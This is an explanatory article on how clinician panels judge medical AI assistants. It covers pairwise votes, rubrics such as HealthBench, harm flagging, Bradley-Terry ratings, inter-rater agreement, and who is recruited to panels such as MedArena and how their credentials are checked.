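# Clinicians as judges of medical AI: who rates the answers, how expertise shapes the ratings, and whom the panels represent

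## How do clinicians' judgements become a ranking of AI models?

Researchers and companies increasingly rank medical AI assistants by asking clinicians to judge their answers. Clinician here means anyone licensed to treat patients, including physicians, nurses, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. The assistants are large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in reply to a question. Some, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose, while others are commercial products built for medicine. Researchers pool the verdicts of a group of clinicians, called an expert preference panel, to rank the models. The ranking depends on who is on the panel and what task they are given, as well as on the answers. In June 2026, two studies ranked a specialised clinical tool and general-purpose models in opposite order. Both studies hid from the raters which system had written each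 answer.

### From exam marks to clinicians' verdicts

For years the standard test of a medical language model was an exam such as MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reported that Google's Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of these questions correctly, about 17 percentage points better than any earlier model. They then had it write free-text answers to 140 medical questions of the kind that members of the public ask, and asked clinicians to judge them. The clinicians found 61.9% of the model's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. They thought 29.7% of the model's answers might lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians' answers.

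Further training produced Med-PaLM, which matched the clinicians on consensus (92.6%) and harm (5.9%). But the raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of its answers, compared with 16.1% for Flan-PaLM and 1.4% for the clinicians. Singhal and colleagues suspect that Med-PaLM made more mistakes because its answers were fuller. Those answers left out important information much less often than Flan-PaLM's (15.3% against 47.6%). Whether the model had caught up with clinicians therefore depended on which question the raters were answering. The figures are also uncertain, because nine clinicians did all the rating and only one of them rated each answer.

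Exams no longer separate the leading models. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) puts accuracy on MedQA at about 99%. The content of exams was always a problem too, because clinicians rarely diagnose from a list of options, and recall of facts is a limited part of what they want from a model. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares judging clinical readiness by exam to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) reports that when clinicians brought their own questions to a comparison website, only 38% were about medical knowledge and evidence. Most of the others concerned treatment, particular cases, paperwork, or how to explain something to a patient. Such questions have no answer key, so someone competent has to read the replies.

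Scores for single answers can also hit a ceiling. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that physicians who rated each answer by itself did not clearly separate the answers of Google's Med-PaLM 2 from those written by physicians. Google's team added a test in which raters saw two answers side by side, and these raters favoured the model's answers on several counts, including factuality and lower likelihood of harm.

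Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, also used side-by-side reading. They took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit forum, put them to ChatGPT, and had three health professionals compare each pair of answers. The raters preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Length probably mattered, since the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and the chatbot's share fell to 62.0% against the longest physician answers. The raters also co-authored the study, and they did not assess accuracy separately. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports the opposite result for questions that health professionals, mostly physicians, had asked about difficult drug treatments. The evaluators rated ChatGPT's information well below the physicians' and found factual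 errors in it three to eight times as often.

Both results predate current models, but researchers still use the designs. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* again used health questions from Reddit, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Assessors rated the physicians' replies lower than the models' in nine of ten areas. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors in Rwanda rated 506 question-and-answer pairs with an adapted Med-PaLM 2 questionnaire. A Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used eleven rating scales. Local clinicians averaged 2.86 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72.

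Most such studies blind their raters, and direct evidence supports doing so. Online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* rated responses as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had.

### One question, three kinds of verdict

In one of the Reddit questions, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar and now had a lump, a headache and a sore neck asked whether they needed to see a doctor. The physician replied with a bare list of danger signs, including vomiting, confusion, vision problems and weakness in a limb, and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT advised a medical evaluation in any case, explained concussion and recommended rest. Its own list of danger signs included seizures and clear fluid from the nose or ears, but not vision problems or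 limb weakness.

In a **pairwise comparison**, the rater sees both answers and says which is better. All three raters that Ayers and colleagues used for this question chose the chatbot, but on a scale of 1 to 5 they scored the physician higher for quality of information, 4.67 to 4.33. They scored the chatbot higher for empathy, 4.67 to 2.33. A vote combines everything the rater cares about into one choice, and here empathy, or simply a fuller answer, seems to have outweighed slightly weaker information. One remedy is to ask for several votes, as Kocaman (2025) did in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, where physicians voted separately on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness and could answer "neutral" or "none". Without the "none" option, a rater who thinks both answers are bad must still choose the less bad one.

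A **rubric** is a written list of criteria for scoring a single answer. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it satisfies, including negative points, divided by the largest positive total available (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The model's score is the average across all conversations, or zero if that average is negative. Here is an invented rubric for the runner.

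| Criterion | Points | Physician | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that call for emergency care | +8 | yes | yes |
| Mentions limb weakness or disturbed vision | +5 | yes | no |
| Mentions seizures or clear fluid from nose or ears | +5 | no | yes |
| Advises rest | +4 | no | yes |
| Sends the runner to a doctor whatever the symptoms | −5 | no | yes |
| **Score** | out of 22 | 13 (59%) | 12 (55%) |

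Without the last criterion, the chatbot wins by 77% to 59%. A physician who thinks any blow to the head warrants a check-up would never have written that criterion, so much of the result is decided before anyone reads an answer. The MedHELM team similarly complains that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive and risk-averse replies. Benchmark designers also choose the scoring rule. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, has 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that satisfies fewer than ten. In both benchmarks, the routine marking is done by an LLM judge, a language model that decides in place of a human rater whether an answer meets each criterion. Physicians therefore influence the ranking mainly through the criteria.

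**Harm flagging** breaks an answer into the actions it recommends. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, and 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings, three for each action. The scale combines appropriateness (how far benefit outweighs harm) with severity grades from the World Health Organization. An answer can err by commission, when it recommends an inappropriate action (telling the runner to carry on with contact sport), or by omission, when it leaves out an appropriate one (failing to mention repeated vomiting). The models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Pairwise voting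 is badly suited to catching omissions because it still produces a winner when both answers leave out the same warning.

### Turning votes into scores

Rubric and harm scores can be averaged to rank models. Votes take more work to turn into a ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Medical panels took their method from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses pairwise votes because a consistent marking scheme is hard to impose on a large crowd. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) later reported over 3 million.

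The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise comparisons into one strength score per AI model. Chess and Go federations rank players with it, as *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) mentions. If model A has strength α and model B has strength β, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and each further step in A's favour multiplies the odds of a win by the same factor. A computer searches for the strengths that make the votes actually cast as probable as possible, which amounts to a logistic regression. Only differences count, since adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction. Leaderboards therefore stretch the numbers onto a friendlier scale, borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a and b as the ratings on that scale,

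P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings from a comparison site for clinicians. In November 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was rated 1128, GPT-4o 1103 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 865, though newer models have since replaced all three. A model's expected share of wins, among comparisons that produce a winner, is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is its rating minus its opponent's. Gemini's 25-point lead over GPT-4o gives 1/1.866, so it should win about 54% of those comparisons. Its 263-point lead over Claude gives 1/1.22, or about 82%.

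First and second place can thus be very close. The 95% confidence intervals here ran from 1093 to 1173 for Gemini and from 1074 to 1138 for GPT-4o, so these votes do not establish which of the two models clinicians on the site preferred. Some studies report a simpler figure, the win difference, which is the share of comparisons a model wins minus the share it loses. A model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win difference of 20 percentage points.

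The standard formula has a term for each AI model but none for the person voting. It treats all votes as if they came from one average rater, so the people who vote most have the most influence on that average. An analyst can add terms, for example to estimate the models' strengths separately for each group of raters.

### Measuring agreement

How much is lost by treating raters as interchangeable depends on how alike they are. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different raters give the same verdict on the same answer. The simplest measure is percent agreement. Suppose two clinicians mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and each accepts 90. If they both accept 84 of the answers and both reject 4, they agree on 88%.

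That sounds better than it is. Two people who accepted 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each clinician had accepted 50 of the 100 answers, and they had both accepted the same 44 and both rejected another 44, percent agreement would still be 88%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.76. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted rubric criteria by type. They agreed 80% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance,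 for a kappa of 0.43.

For scores on a scale, researchers tend to use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that is due to one source. If the scores in a study have a variance of 2.0, with 1.2 from real differences between answers, 0.2 from some raters being stricter than others, and 0.6 from everything else, the ICC is 0.6 for answers and 0.1 for raters. Ideally the ICC is high for answers and low for raters, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which source it refers to. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, 20 clinicians rated 56 model outputs, and the ICC between clinicians was 0.43, which is lower than one would like.

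The interpretation of an ICC also depends on two details. The first is whether it describes a single rater or an average over several, since some studies report one and some the other. A single-rater value of 0.40 becomes 0.67 when three such raters' scores are averaged, even though the raters agree no more than before. The second is whether the analysis treats the raters as a random sample from a larger pool or as the only raters of interest, a choice that Kocaman describes. If they are the only raters of interest, even a high ICC supports no conclusion about clinicians outside the study.

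### Strict raters and divided raters

Some kinds of disagreement between clinicians distort a ranking much more than others. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score high or low, whichever model wrote the answer. Suppose a generous clinician would give model A an 8 and model B a 7, while a strict colleague would give them a 6 and a 5. If each clinician scores only one answer, and the strict one gets A, then B wins by 7 to 6 even though both clinicians think A is better. In a pairwise comparison, each clinician sees both answers and votes for A, so the difference in leniency doesn't affect the result. It can still have an effect if there is a "neither" button, which strict raters may press more often. Leniency may be a modest problem in any case. In 60,896 verdicts that physicians gave on HealthBench criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 0.0043 of a total variance of 0.1807 to which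 physician gave the verdict, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 2.4%.

A rater-by-model interaction occurs when groups of raters differ in which models they favour. No pairwise design removes it, because the groups' preferences themselves differ. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Raters | Mean score, model A | Mean score, model B | Comparisons that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital specialists | 8.0 | 7.0 | 65% |
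| Family physicians | 5.5 | 6.0 | 40% |

The family physicians score 1.75 points lower on average. That alone would not affect the ranking, because they would give A 6.25 and B 5.25 and vote as the specialists do. But they also rank the models differently, so the overall ranking depends on who is on the panel. If specialists cast 80% of the votes, A wins 60% of comparisons and leads by about 70 points on the 400-point scale. If they cast 20%, A wins 45% and trails by about 35 points. The models tie when specialists cast 40% of the votes, and B leads below that share.

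If a panel has the wrong mix of people, collecting more votes from the same mix does not correct its ranking of the models. The extra votes only narrow the confidence interval around that panel's order. High agreement among the raters does not solve the problem either, since a panel made up entirely of specialists could have an excellent kappa and still rank the models in an order that most family physicians would reject.

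Whether a mix of clinicians is wrong depends on the target population, meaning the clinicians whose judgements the ranking is meant to represent, such as all physicians practising in the United States or all nurses in one hospital system. Researchers invite clinicians from a sampling frame, which is a list such as a national register or the users of a platform, and clinicians missing from it cannot take part. Those on the list then decide whether to participate, and because of this self-selection, participants may differ from those who decline. In the invented example, the mix would be wrong if specialists accepted the invitation more readily than family physicians.

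## Who sits on the panels, and how are their credentials checked?

Some panels are open to any clinician who signs up; for others, a company or hospital chose the members and sometimes paid them. MedArena, the comparison website whose ratings illustrated the Bradley-Terry model above, has an open panel, and its developers have described the members in some detail.

### MedArena

Wu and colleagues opened the site in early March 2025. A clinician types in their own question, leaving out protected patient information. The site picks two of its twelve models at random and shows their answers side by side without naming them. Once both answers are complete, the clinician can choose A, B, "tie" or "neither", and can add a reason. Clinicians can also ask follow-up questions before they vote, as they did in about 20% of conversations, and the vote then covers the whole exchange. After voting, they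 can have the site pick two models again for the same question. Anyone who has cast 20 votes can see a personal ranking as well as the public one. The paper mentions no payment, so clinicians seem to take part for the answers and perhaps out of curiosity.

By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes. Among those who stated their credentials, more than 84% were MDs or DOs, the two degrees that US physicians hold. The rest included physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Of the whole panel, 62% had at least five years of licensed experience and 19% had more than 20. They came from 106 subspecialties, most often internal medicine (13%), family medicine (7%) and general practice (5%). The other 103 subspecialties made up about three quarters of the panel but averaged fewer than three people each, far too few to tell what kidney specialists, for example, prefer.

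Clinicians cast an average of 4.4 votes each, but most cast only a few and a small number cast many. (The chart of votes per clinician covers 305 people instead of 357, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The most active members therefore have more influence on the ranking. For example, if 20 of them had cast 20 votes each, under 6% of the panel would have cast a quarter of the votes.

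Most US doctors could join easily by signing in through Doximity, a professional network that confirms each account belongs to a licensed US clinician. According to Wu and colleagues, over 80% of US doctors have joined Doximity. Users can instead enter a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that US healthcare providers use for billing, and the site looks it up automatically. Clinicians outside the US have to supply something like a national ID or an institutional email address, but nobody verifies it, because countries have no common system of credentials. Wu and colleagues do not report how many people joined by each route, so the share of unverified voters is unknown.

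Jeff Tangney, a co-author of the paper, works at Doximity, which has an AI assistant called DoxGPT. Neither DoxGPT nor its rival OpenEvidence is on the leaderboard, because outside software cannot send them questions automatically. Still, Doximity gave clinicians a way to join the panel and helped report the results.

The November 2025 leaderboard contains ten models. The paper's main table and supplement give slightly different Bradley-Terry ratings for them. The last column of the table below shows ratings that Wu and colleagues adjusted for style by including length, headings, lists, bold text and citations as terms in the formula.

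| Model | Main table | Supplement | Supplement, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1139 | 1093 |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1119 | 1110 |
| Perplexity Sonar (Llama 3.1) | 1021 | 1041 | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 1031 | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 992 | 1011 | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 1004 | 995 |
| o1 | 981 | 987 | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 976 | 964 |
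| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 882 | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 810 | 823 |

The paper's text lists the top model's rating as 1110, which matches neither table. The paper does not explain these differences, but they matter little because the supplement's unadjusted ratings are only 6 to 24 points higher than the main table's and put the models in the same order. The 95% confidence intervals for most models are wider than that, extending 30 to 55 points in each direction.

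A more important problem is that the tables omit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Wu and colleagues place second in the text, between Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and GPT-4o. They added it in April 2025, a month after the launch, and it is apparently one of two models left out for having too few votes. After the adjustment for style, Gemini 2.5 Pro rises to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking drops to third. Wu and colleagues also call Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest-rated model, although Gemini 1.5 Flash is below it in both tables. The interval for Gemini 1.5 Flash runs from 541 to 943, so its position is very uncertain.

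Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, so the 1,571 votes average about 24 per pair. Results for individual fields also rest on few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking won 20 of its 27 comparisons on cardiology questions, GPT-4o won 16 of 24 on imaging, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology with 8 wins out of 13, which is barely better than chance. The fields are those of the questions, so the people voting on cardiology answers may not have been cardiologists.

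### OpenAI's physicians

OpenAI recruited physicians to write the criteria for HealthBench. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, describes them as 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, however, the company says the physicians have practised in 60 countries, so one who once worked in Lagos and now works in London could count towards both Nigeria and Britain. Even if each physician counted only once, the average would be between four and five per country, and an even spread is unlikely.

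Many of these physicians also graded answers, which let OpenAI compare its LLM judge with human raters. The 60,896 verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed came from 186 of the 262 physicians, an average of 327 each. Usually two physicians graded each case. OpenAI released the verdicts with anonymous codes in place of names, so to study whether specialty affected the grading, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's field from the kinds of questions that person had graded most.

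The physicians have since rated many more answers. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that more than 260 licensed physicians across 60 countries of practice had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years. By June the total had passed 700,000, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). That is roughly 2,700 per physician, so the work is more like a regular job than an occasional favour. OpenAI does not explain in either announcement how it found the physicians, what it pays them or how it checked their licences.

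OpenAI uses the physicians' feedback both to train and to test its models. A model trained on these physicians' preferences may do well on criteria they wrote without being better by other clinicians' standards. This could happen even if every physician graded honestly.

For the June announcement, OpenAI also asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate group of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of the physicians and OpenAI's older models. But OpenAI does not report how many reviewers took part, where they practised or what their specialties were, so it is hard to tell whose preferences the ratings reflect.

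The follow-up benchmark, HealthBench Professional, concerns clinicians' own use of AI. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. The physicians worked in three phases:

1. A physician held a conversation with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for the profession, wrote a rubric for the answer and rated the answer from 1 to 7.
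2. Another physician reviewed the conversation for realism and difficulty, and checked the rubric.
3. A final reviewer resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the medicine was correct.

The process reduced 15,079 candidate examples to 525. In about a third of these, the physicians were trying to make the model fail, and the others came from ordinary clinical, academic and research work. The tasks cover 28 specialties, but ten specialties account for 57.7% of the tasks.

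OpenMFM points out that this method could distort comparisons between companies. The physicians judged difficulty by how well OpenAI's own models performed, and OpenAI then selected for hard cases, but a question that is hard for OpenAI's models may be easy for a rival's, or the reverse. *InclusionMed* (2026), published in November, uses the benchmark for such a comparison, as one of five tests for ranking 22 models from 11 families. GPT-5.4 marks the answers against the rubrics of the 190 physicians, who may never have used some of the models being ranked.

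### The Lausanne hospital project

A project at Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) drew on 241 clinicians from 22 specialties, who wrote more than 3,700 short patient cases and gave over 12,500 evaluations of AI answers, or about 15 cases and 52 evaluations each. The project is part of MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare and score answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from the wider platform, given by over 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries.

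CHUV used the clinicians' judgements both to adjust a 70-billion-parameter medical language model and to assess the result. It reports that the adjusted model improved on the original in eleven respects, including safety and clarity, and came close to leading commercial systems. This arrangement is sensible for a hospital that wants a model to suit its own staff's preferences, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians elsewhere would like the model. CHUV's announcement has no breakdown by profession or seniority, and no information about pay or credential checks.

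The amount of work per person differs enormously between these panels.

| Panel | Size | Profession | Specialties | Countries | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena | 357 | Mostly physicians | 106 subspecialties | US and others, split not given | 4 votes |
| HealthBench | 262 | Physicians | 26 | 60 | 327 verdicts, among the 186 who graded |
| HealthBench Professional | 190 | Physicians | 28 among the tasks | 50 | 79 candidate examples |
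| Lausanne | 241 | Clinicians, no breakdown | 22 | Not given | 15 cases and 52 evaluations |

A clinician who tries MedArena once or twice probably reacts as an ordinary user would. Someone who has graded hundreds of answers has learned the rubric, and perhaps how the models tend to answer. That may make the grading more consistent, but it also makes the grader less like a typical clinician.

### Invitations and paid recruitment

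Researchers can also approach clinicians directly. Of the two blinded studies of June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 149 physicians who had answered emailed surveys, and the other used a panel of 12 clinicians, as TechTarget reports.

AI developers often pay a recruiter to find the experts. Palazzolo reports in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* that Mercor finds contractors, many of them experts in fields such as medicine, for OpenAI and other developers. Mercor's listing *Physician (Generalist)* offers $115 to $150 an hour for part-time remote work. Applicants join a standing pool of physicians. They send a CV and take an interview with an AI, which together take about 20 minutes, and Mercor then verifies their licence and background. When a project needs their specialty,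 Mercor invites them to a separate listing that names the client, the hours and the rate.

The work includes writing a case from one's own practice with a model answer, and grading an AI system's diagnostic reasoning. Physicians also flag advice that a textbook would support but that would be wrong for the particular patient, for example because of another illness. Mercor asks for board certification (the US specialty qualification) and an active, unrestricted licence. It also welcomes final-year residents, who would not normally be board-certified yet, so the requirements seem flexible.

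A broader listing, Mercor's *Healthcare Expert*, offers $60 to $180 an hour, depending on the project. It is open to nurses, pharmacists, dentists and psychologists, as well as people in healthcare administration and medical writing. Mercor requires a "clinical credential" and professional experience but doesn't mention an active licence. A developer who reports that "medical experts" graded its model could therefore mean practising specialists or people who no longer treat patients.

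Mercor's *Medical Expert*, an older listing, was for a six-week project with "a leading AI lab". Applicants needed an MD or DO and at least two years of clinical practice in the US. The advertised pay was $130 to $150 an hour for 20 or more hours a week, or at least $15,600 over the six weeks. Twenty hours a week is a lot to add to a full-time clinical job, so the project probably appealed most to physicians who work part-time or are between posts.

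Visa status and referrals also affect who joins. Mercor cannot take people on H-1B visas, which many foreign doctors working in the US hold. It pays members for referrals, currently 20% of the new recruit's earnings, up to four times the recruit's hourly rate. Physicians are likely to refer colleagues, who may share their training, hospital or city, so referrals can enlarge the pool without making it much more varied.

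The older project paid its top performers a weekly bonus of $30 an hour, but the listing does not define good performance. A bonus for careful written explanations would probably improve the ratings, but one for agreeing with other raters would give physicians a reason to guess the majority view and withhold an unusual but correct objection. None of these listings names the developer, so the rates cannot be tied to HealthBench or any other published panel.

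### What a credential check proves

An NPI is weaker evidence of credentials than it may seem. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, assigns these ten-digit numbers so that insurers can identify providers. CMS's *NPI Fact Sheet* (2024) states that having a number does not ensure that a provider is licensed or credentialed. The number is permanent, and the register relies on providers to supply their own details and report changes, according to Brown University's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System*. A personal trainer with no clinical licence obtained at least twenty NPIs in four years.

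CMS runs some checks, such as looking for providers who have died and comparing addresses with postal records. But it also publishes the register in monthly files that users can download, so the numbers are not secret. A successful lookup on a website shows that an NPI exists, but not that it belongs to the person who typed it, unless the site also confirms their identity. Wu and colleagues mention only the lookup. Nothing suggests that impostors have voted on MedArena, where they would have little to gain, but the incentive would grow if companies began to advertise their leaderboard positions.

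A full licence check compares a rater's identity with the licensing authority's records. It confirms that raters are who they say they are and have the right to practise. Excluding laypeople and impostors is the main advantage of a clinicians' panel over a public website such as Chatbot Arena.

A licence does not show that someone still sees patients. A physician who moved into management ten years ago may still hold one, and might not notice when an answer recommends a treatment that has since gone out of use. In its physician listing, Mercor tries to address this by asking for active practice, or practice recent enough that the applicant can "still explain the reasoning behind a call".

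A medical licence also doesn't show competence in the field of the question. A US licence covers medicine in general, so a licensed dermatologist can vote on an answer about heart failure. Board certification is more informative if the organisers use it to assign questions. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI assigned each task to a physician from a relevant specialty to get human answers to compare with the models'. On MedArena, the clinicians write the questions, and many presumably ask about their own patients, but they may well turn to an AI system when a problem lies outside their field.

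Credentials don't show how carefully a rater reads. On MedArena, clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds and a mean of two and a half minutes on each pair of answers. The median length was 4,386 characters for the answers they preferred and 3,804 for those they did not. Together that is around 1,300 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Only the slowest tenth of evaluations took over five and a half minutes. Some clinicians may have started reading while the models were still writing, and an expert can often reject a bad answer after one paragraph. Even so, most votes probably followed a quick skim, so clinicians could easily have missed an error in the last few lines of an otherwise good answer.

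Organisers can supervise a small group of clinicians more closely. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared AI systems' answers with those of eight physicians, who worked through cases for about six hours in the same room in Warsaw. The researchers recruited the physicians through professional contacts and required a valid Polish licence, current practice or training in family medicine, general practice or internal medicine, and no involvement in developing Doctorina, the clinical AI system under test. Five were specialists and three were second-year residents. Each could practise on a trial case the day before, and an independent observer watched for breaches of the rules. The study paid these eight and a separate group of physicians who evaluated the answers.

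## How far do clinicians agree with one another, and why do they disagree?

Even well-credentialed physicians often disagree about whether an AI answer is acceptable. The most extensive evidence comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who analyzed 60,896 HealthBench verdicts to find the sources of disagreement. Each verdict is one physician's judgment of whether an answer met a particular criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

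Much of that agreement would have happened by chance, because the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people giving random verdicts in that proportion would agree on 64.6% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Cohen's kappa is therefore about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. This approximation assumes that all physicians marked the criterion as met at the same rate and that every case had exactly two raters, although only 94.1% of cases did.

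### Dividing up the variation

Borgohain and Mariathas used a mixed model, a form of regression that estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each of several sources. They counted a met criterion as 1 and an unmet one as 0, and treated each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's adjustment + criterion's adjustment + remainder

A lenient physician has a positive adjustment, and a criterion that few answers meet has a negative one. The remainder is whatever the first three terms don't predict. The model estimates how much each term varies.

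| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.066, so physicians' pass rates typically differ from the average of 76% by six or seven percentage points. Roughly two thirds of physicians would pass between 69% and 82% of the same cases. These differences cause few of the disagreements. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians they had identified as outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

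The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts mostly because some criteria are easier to satisfy than others, which physicians can agree about. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreements between physicians instead of verdicts, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method.

Some of the remaining 81.8% of the variance reflects agreement, because the model has no term for the individual answer. When one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't, the difference goes into the remainder even if every physician sees it. The approximate kappa allows a rough correction. If raters have equal pass rates, kappa equals the correlation between their verdicts, so two physicians who judge the same case share about 36% of the variance. The criterion accounts for nearly 16 points of that, and the other 20 or so must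 come from differences between answers that both physicians recognise. Subtracting those 20 points from the remainder leaves about 60% of the variance as disagreement that general strictness does not explain.

### Borderline answers and missing information

Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of verdicts in an answer's favour. Physicians split in only 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and in 38.5% of cases where it was below half. The curve fitted to all the cases is an inverted U, with disagreement lowest for clearly good and clearly bad answers. The evidence is weaker for the bad answers, because the below-half group also includes doubtful ones and only the fitted curve shows physicians agreeing on the clearly bad ones.

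Part of the inverted U is arithmetic. Two independent physicians will split 18% of the time if each has a 90% chance of passing an answer, and half the time if each has a 50% chance. Quality and disagreement are also calculated from the same verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case in question out of an answer's quality score, quality still predicted splits, but it explained about 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%.

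Missing information also made disagreement more likely. For 8,526 cases, Borgohain and Mariathas had labels from a separate group exercise in which physicians recorded what kind of uncertainty each question involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
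| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.55 means that the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. The injured runner's question on Reddit shows how missing information might cause a split. A blow to the head is more dangerous for someone who takes a blood thinner, but the question doesn't mention medication. One physician might fail an answer that doesn't ask about it, while another might assume the runner is healthy and pass the same answer. Where medicine itself is uncertain, physicians may agree more easily, because they can all expect a good answer to admit the uncertainty.

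A second set of labels gives a similar result. Physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases where the question gave too little context, compared with 25.8% where it gave enough. But the comparisons do not appear to hold the criterion constant, so some of the gap could come from criteria that are harder to apply to incomplete questions. The uncertainty labels also explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Organisers who write their own test questions could still remove some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but the questions would then be less like those people ask.

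Little else predicted when physicians would disagree. Answer length, the question's specialty and an indirect test of whether physicians were working in their own field made no reliable difference. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A model that combined such features predicted disagreement barely better than chance, and one based on the full text did no better than chance.

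### What the 2.4% leaves open

The small physician effect suggests that physicians differ little in overall leniency, but they could still differ in which AI models they favor (a rater-by-model interaction). For example, if half the physicians passed 90% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's, and the other half did the reverse, each physician would pass 75% of answers overall. The physician effect would be zero, yet the two halves would rank the models in opposite order. Borgohain and Mariathas included no term for the AI model that wrote the answer or for groups of raters, so any such interaction would be included in the remainder.

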